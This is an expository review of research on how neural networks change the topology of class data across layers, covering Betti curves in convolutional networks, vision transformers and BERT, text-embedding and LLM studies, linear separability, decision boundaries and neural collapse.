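Magai compared convolutional networks with a ten-block vision transformer, trained on CIFAR-10. The total lengths of the piece and loop bars fell with depth in the convolutional networks but hardly changed from block to block in the transformer. The transformer's totals did shrink at every depth during training. Across 16 vision transformers trained with different settings, those with lower piece totals in the last layer tended to have higher test accuracy (correlation −0.867).

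Magai attributes the difference to architecture. Convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through, while a vision transformer keeps the same number of patches. He also tested ConvMixer, a hybrid that divides the image into patches but processes them with convolutions. Its curves looked more like those of a convolutional network, so dividing the image into patches isn't enough to prevent the fall.

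The comparison is confounded, however, because Magai averaged each channel over the whole image in convolutional networks but took the first token in transformers. The first token starts out the same for every image, so the total length of its piece bars is zero before the first block and has to rise before it can fall. Averaging over the patch tokens instead would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of vector. If the averaged tokens also gave a flat curve, an explanation based on architecture would be more convincing.

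Magai applied the same measures to BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, using tweets labelled with eight emotions. In poorly trained models, the totals rose through the twelve layers. He concludes that the gradual reduction holds for convolutional networks and BERT but not for vision transformers. Since the result for language models depends on how far training has progressed, attention alone probably neither causes nor prevents the fall.

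One could test this directly by training small transformers on the nine discs of D-I, with each point's two coordinates as two tokens. Once the transformers reach near-perfect accuracy, one could compute β0 after every block with the 2020 neighbour graph. Doing this for both the class token and the full list of tokens would show whether the result depends on the choice of vector.

### Text embeddings and prompts without classes

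Two studies of language models also use one vector per text, but they pool texts from different classes. Gourgoulias, Ghalyan and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating class separability of text embeddings with persistent homology*, tracked three small sentence-embedding models while fine-tuning them on tasks such as recognising emotions. After each pass through the training data, they averaged the last layer's token vectors for each text in a separate set and computed the piece bars of the whole cloud. They trained only the last layer and the classifier on top of it, and they didn't follow the texts from layer to layer.

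They divided the bar lengths p by the longest one and calculated a score:

S = 1 − (mean(p) − min(p)) − variance(p)

For example, two tight clusters might give eight bars of length 0.1 and one of length 1, which have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.08, so S = 0.82. The score rose during training at about the same pace as the accuracy of a simple classifier, which suggests that it can help decide, without labels, when to stop training.

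The score is weaker evidence about topology. Gourgoulias and colleagues assume that classifiers tend to simplify topology during training, and cite the 2020 study in support. Their own counterexample shows that separable classes can still join into a single piece. It has two parallel rows of ten points, one for each class, with every point one unit from its nearest neighbours. A straight line separates the classes, yet all the points join into one piece at ε = 1. Every bar has the same length, so the formula gives this single piece the maximum score of 1.

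In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) followed a cloud of points through the layers of four text-generating models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia 6.9B). Each point represented the last token of one prompt in a data set. At every layer, they joined each point to its nearest neighbours and filled in the triangles and larger groups whose members were all joined, up to a fixed size.

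Gardinazzi and colleagues linked each pair of neighbouring layers by keeping the edges and groups present in both. This method, called zigzag persistence, gives a barcode whose bars run over layers instead of scales. A long bar represents a piece or loop that survives through many layers, and many short bars mean that the prompts are changing neighbours quickly. They found that the prompts rearranged rapidly at first, kept stable relations through the middle layers, went through a transition, and rearranged again before the output.

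These phases describe how long features last, not how many a class has. The idea of a class becoming a single piece also needs some adapting, because a text generator in effect chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary, about 128,000 in Llama 3.1. One could treat all prompts with the same correct next token as a class and run the zigzag method on each class separately. That would give a Betti curve comparable to those of 2020 and show whether features persist from one layer to the next.

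### Clouds of tokens and graphs of attention

Other work on transformers measures a single input at a time. For *TGO-IV*, the fourth part of the Transformer Geometry Observatory project, Kapil and Upla (2026) trained ViT-Small/16 on 100 classes of ImageNet and computed persistent homology at different layers and stages of training. Each point cloud contained the 197 tokens of a single validation image, so it doesn't directly describe the shape of a class.

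The number of pieces at each scale changed little across the layers. Training had a larger effect. As it progressed, the tokens joined into one piece at smaller and smaller scales. Kapil and Upla note that 197 points in 384 dimensions are too few to recover the topology of an underlying manifold, and they claim only to compare barcodes. They hypothesise that higher-dimensional structure forms during training and later becomes simpler. The evidence for this is thin, since they report almost no cavities throughout.

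*TIPS* (2026) likewise computes pieces and loops for the tokens of one question given to a language model. *Hidden Holes* (2024) compares the input embeddings of sentences with a language model's deeper activations for the same sentences, without dividing them into classes. In a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time, the deeper activations developed complex topology during training, while the embeddings' topology stayed nearly constant.

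Attention graphs are even further from the 2020 claim, because their Betti numbers count pieces and loops among the tokens of one text rather than among the texts of a class. Kushnareva and colleagues (2022), whose work Świder describes, computed these numbers from BERT's attention weights, which form a graph with tokens as nodes. A classifier trained on the numbers matched BERT's own results on text classification, so they do contain information about a text's class.

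## Does classification require each class to become topologically trivial?

Classification doesn't require this. The last step of the 2020 classifiers only requires the two classes to lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, which they can do whatever their Betti numbers. For example, two rings of radius 1 centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) each have β1 = 1, and the vertical line through the origin separates them. If trained networks do reduce each class to one piece without holes, the need to separate the classes can't be the whole cause. Narrow layers or the way training works might also contribute.

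### What a flat boundary requires

A flat boundary separates classes A and B if there are a vector w and a number c such that

w · a + c > 0 for every a in A, and w · b + c < 0 for every b in B

A hyperplane can strictly separate two compact classes exactly when their convex hulls don't overlap. The convex hull of a class, the smallest convex set that contains it, has one piece and no holes whatever the shape of the class, so this condition doesn't limit the class's Betti numbers.

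A wide enough network can always meet this condition without merging points, just as a third neuron lifts Olah's disc out of its ring. If A and B are compact and don't touch, some continuous function h equals 1 on A and 0 on B. The injective map x ↦ (x, h(x)) then lifts A above B, so a flat boundary can separate them. In D-I, this map would lift the nine discs out of the holes in class b, leaving every piece and hole intact. A large enough ReLU network can approximate h closely while passing x through unchanged.

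The invertible residual networks of Behrmann and colleagues, for example, classify CIFAR-10 almost as accurately as ordinary networks, although none of their blocks can change a Betti number.

Making each class topologically trivial isn't sufficient for linear separation either. A U-shaped region and a small disc between its arms are both topologically trivial, but no straight line separates them because the disc lies in the convex hull of the U. A network that produced these two regions would still have to make them linearly separable.

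Separation does constrain how the classes lie relative to each other. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* contains a precise result of this kind about linking numbers. We find the linking number of two closed curves in three dimensions by choosing a direction along each curve and projecting both onto a plane. Each crossing between the two curves counts as +1 or −1, depending on the directions, and the linking number is half the sum. Two rings joined like links in a chain have a linking number of 1 or −1.

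Ren and Lim prove that if a flat boundary separates two curves, their linking number is zero. Each curve can shrink to a point on its own side of the boundary without touching the other. While the curves stay apart, their linking number varies continuously, and because it is always a whole number, it can't change. It is zero for two separate points, so it must also be zero for the original curves. A network that classifies linked rings perfectly must therefore unlink them, but each can remain a ring.

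Two curves with a linking number of zero can still be impossible to separate with a plane. For example, two concentric circles in the same plane have no crossings, but no plane in three dimensions can separate them. Linking still seems to matter for real images. Ren and Lim estimated linking between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes from samples of images, and the more strongly linked pairs tended to be harder for the kinds of network that can't unlink curves at a fixed width.

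### Measuring the decision boundary instead

Before the 2020 experiments, *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (2018) had warned that a class's internal structure can mislead an analysis that studies each class separately. It proposed measuring the boundary between the classes instead.

Petri and Leitão (2020), in *On the Topological Expressive Power of Neural Networks*, likewise describe a network architecture by the topology of the decision boundaries it can produce. Beshkov credits them with arguing that the topology of the classes is irrelevant to a linear classifier as long as the last layer separates them. *Topological Complexity of Decision Boundaries*, a companion paper by Leitão, gives the example of two concentric circles. They are hard to classify "not because they are circles, but because they are concentric", and the same circles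 would be easy to classify if they were side by side.

Leitão's thesis *Topological Expressiveness of Neural Networks* (2021), supervised by Petri, applies the argument to the 2020 study. He writes that simpler classes "by no means" imply that a network has disentangled them. Naitzat and colleagues had partly conceded this by noting that they observe the decision boundary only indirectly. The boundary between their simulated classes is complicated at the input and flat at the output, so it must become simpler somewhere in the network, even if the Betti numbers of the classes never change.

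To track this, Leitão defined the boundary at each layer as the set of points equally far from the nearest example of each class. With this definition, linearly separable classes always have a topologically trivial boundary. Suppose w points from B's side towards A's side. As x moves in the direction of w, the difference

|x − a|² − |x − b|²

falls at the constant rate 2w · (a − b) for every pair of examples a and b. Every line in the direction of w therefore crosses the boundary exactly once, which makes the boundary a flat sheet with bumps in it.

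Leitão equates a trivial boundary with linear separability, but classes that no line separates can also have a trivial boundary. Let A be the point (0, 1) and let B be the points (−2, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 0). The boundary is a single U-shaped curve without a loop, but no line separates the classes because A lies on the segment between (−2, 1) and (2, 1).

Leitão trained networks to 95% accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. To sample the boundary at a layer, he scattered points at random and repeatedly moved each one towards the surface halfway between its nearest examples from different classes. He then computed persistent homology on these points, using a distance that adjusts for their local density. The boundary became less complex with depth for every architecture and activation function he tried.

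This supports the idea that networks simplify the classification problem layer by layer, but it also has sampling problems. A boundary in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images has 783 dimensions, too many for any practical sample to cover well.

Leitão also concludes that the boundary's topology can change only if a layer isn't a homeomorphism, and he attributes the fall in tanh networks to the limits of computer arithmetic. The lifted discs of D-I are a counterexample. In the plane, the boundary consists of nine closed curves, one around each disc. After the lift, which is injective, the classes are linearly separable and the boundary is a single sheet. A tanh network that widens its input could therefore simplify the boundary in exact arithmetic, without merging any points.

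### Why training may simplify the classes anyway

Beshkov accepts that the argument about linear classifiers makes intuitive sense, but says it "fails to capture the behavior of actual networks". His main example is neural collapse, the late-training state in which the last-layer activations of each class shrink towards their mean. He cites Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) and Rangamani and colleagues (2023), and calls the collapse a topological simplification that happens even though the classifier doesn't need it.

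The usual loss function gives one reason to expect collapse. Cross-entropy, which Naitzat and colleagues used, penalises a network according to the probability it assigns to the correct class. With two classes, let m be the margin, the output for the correct class minus the output for the other. The loss for one example is

log(1 + e^(−m))

An example is classified correctly as soon as m is positive, but its loss never reaches zero, so training continues to change the network after it classifies every example correctly.

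For a given average margin, the loss is also lower when margins within a class are similar. Two examples with margins of 2 and 6 have an average loss of about 0.065, while two with margins of 4 have an average loss of about 0.018. With any number of classes, cross-entropy is a convex function of the last-layer activations when the final weights are fixed, so moving every activation to its class mean never raises the average loss. It also reduces the average squared length of the activations, which helps if training penalises large ones.

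This argument explains why collapse is favourable, but doesn't prove that training reaches it. It assumes the activations can vary freely, whereas a real network must produce them from its inputs with one set of weights. It also applies only to the last layer, so a network could keep its classes spread out through most of its depth and shrink them at the end.

The loss also does not depend on every direction in the last layer. With two classes, it depends only on the difference between the two outputs. Suppose the last layer has three dimensions and the outputs depend only on x. One class could form a ring in the plane x = 3 and the other a ring in the plane x = −3. All examples of a class would then have the same margin, and shrinking each ring to a point in its plane would not lower the loss. Only some other pressure, such as a penalty on large activations, would remove the loops.

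### Measuring collapse

The usual measure of neural collapse compares the variation within classes to the variation between them. Let Σ_W be the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class means, and Σ_B the covariance matrix of the class means around the overall mean. For C classes, the measure is

(1/C) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, which inverts it in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all others. The measure approaches zero as the classes contract relative to the distances between their means.

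Because of the pseudoinverse, the measure excludes variation in directions where the class means are equal. For the rings in the planes x = 3 and x = −3, the means differ only in x, and neither ring varies in x, so the measure is zero whatever the rings' size. The measure can therefore be zero even when β1 = 1 in both classes.

A simpler ratio, which includes every direction, divides the average squared distance of the activations from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. For two rings of radius r with their centres 3 units on either side of the origin, the ratio is r²/9. But even a tiny ratio doesn't constrain the Betti numbers, since a ring of radius 0.001 has the same Betti numbers as a ring of radius 1.

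This is a problem for Beshkov's reply. Shrinking a class towards its mean changes its geometry but not its topology, unless different points coincide. At any finite stage of training, a class can be almost collapsed and still have all its pieces and holes. Neural collapse simplifies the topology only in the limit, where the whole class becomes one point.

Beshkov also cites Stephenson and colleagues (2021), who link memorisation of the training data to class manifolds that lose radius and dimension with depth. A true loss of dimension would be stronger evidence of merging, because an injective layer preserves the dimension of a compact class. It still wouldn't imply simpler topology, since a network can flatten a solid doughnut into a flat ring, which has the same Betti numbers. Measured dimension, like measured Betti numbers, also depends on scale. For example, a disc squeezed into a very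 thin ellipse looks like a line segment unless the sample is dense enough to show its width.

### How shrinking affects measured Betti numbers

When the scale ε is a fixed Euclidean distance, any class that shrinks enough will measure as topologically trivial. Once ε is at least the diameter of the class's point cloud, all the points are within ε of each other, so the Vietoris–Rips complex is a full simplex, with β0 = 1 and no holes.

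Uniform shrinking doesn't change graph geodesic distances, so the same class would keep its measured Betti numbers however small it became, at least in exact arithmetic. Dividing all the distances in a class's point cloud by the largest one also removes the effect of uniform shrinking.

Leitão tested this kind of sensitivity by enlarging a data set and comparing its barcodes before and after. He measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which pairs the features of two barcodes as closely as possible and combines the remaining mismatches. The table shows the results for loops.

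| Change to the data | Euclidean distance | Leitão's density-adjusted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged 5 times | 318.4 | 6.1 |
| Enlarged 25 times | 1,579.8 | 6.1 |
| Enlarged 100 times | 6,305.2 | 6.1 |
| tanh | 237.8 | 32.2 |

The columns use different units, so 318.4 and 6.1 can't be compared directly. The second column stays at 6.1 however much the data is enlarged. It changes under tanh, which is also injective but stretches the data unevenly.

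The falling curves from 2020 were computed with graph geodesic distance, so uniform collapse can't explain them. Uneven collapse could still explain them if it brought the pieces closer together relative to the spacing of the sampled points. Studies that use Euclidean distance without rescaling can't rule out even uniform collapse.

### What the end of the network can show

Part of the simplification at the end of a network follows from its architecture. The output layer of the 2020 networks has two neurons, so each class becomes a set in the plane, where it can't enclose a cavity. The nine cavities of D-III therefore have to disappear by that layer, even in an untrained network. The score function then reduces the two numbers to one, and a set of points on a line has no loops either, so only the number of pieces can still vary.

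The score function also hides differences between pieces. It gives class a the probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where m is the first output minus the second. Suppose one piece of the class has values of m between 5 and 6 and another has values between 50 and 51. The first piece gets scores of about 0.993 to 0.998, and the second gets scores so close to 1 that a computer in double precision rounds them to 1. The pieces are 44 units apart in m but less than 0.01 apart in their scores. At a Euclidean scale of 0.01, the class has one piece after the score function, although it clearly had two before.

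Naitzat and colleagues trained their networks until the scores were close to 0 and 1, so a single cluster for each class at the output is weak evidence about the earlier layers. The hidden layers are more informative because they are wide enough to preserve every piece and hole.

Saving each network when it first classifies all the training examples correctly, and again after thousands more passes through the data, could separate out the effects of late training. If the Betti curves in the hidden layers were the same both times, the late push towards extreme scores would not be responsible for the fall. If the fall appeared mainly in the second set of curves, the networks would have solved the problem before simplifying their classes.

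### When the network needs the lost detail

Some tasks work against simplification. If a decoder can reconstruct every input of a class exactly from some layer, the network must be injective on that class up to that layer, because two inputs with the same representation would get the same reconstruction. If the class is compact, its true Betti numbers can't have changed by that layer.

Approximate reconstruction gives a weaker guarantee. If every reconstruction is within δ of its input, two merged inputs can be at most 2δ apart. A network that reconstructs every point of D-I with an error less than half the smallest gap between discs therefore can't merge any two discs. It could still merge points within a disc, or fill in a hole narrower than 2δ.

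This reasoning fits the finding by Shaw and colleagues that predictive coding networks merged the discs later than feedforward ones, but doesn't fully explain it. Their predictive coding networks produced inputs from a class label alone, which doesn't identify any particular disc. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce each input from the hidden activations that input produces, would test this reasoning more directly.

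The difference between merging and shrinking also matters if someone later wants finer labels. Suppose a network has learned only to tell class a from class b in D-I, and a new final layer has to identify which of the nine discs a point belongs to. No final layer can do this for points from different discs that the network has merged. If the network has instead shrunk the whole class uniformly, any discs that a flat boundary could separate before are still separable with larger weights, although differences smaller than the computer's precision are lost. Measured at a large enough Euclidean scale, the class would have one piece and no holes in both networks, but quotient homology could in principle distinguish them.
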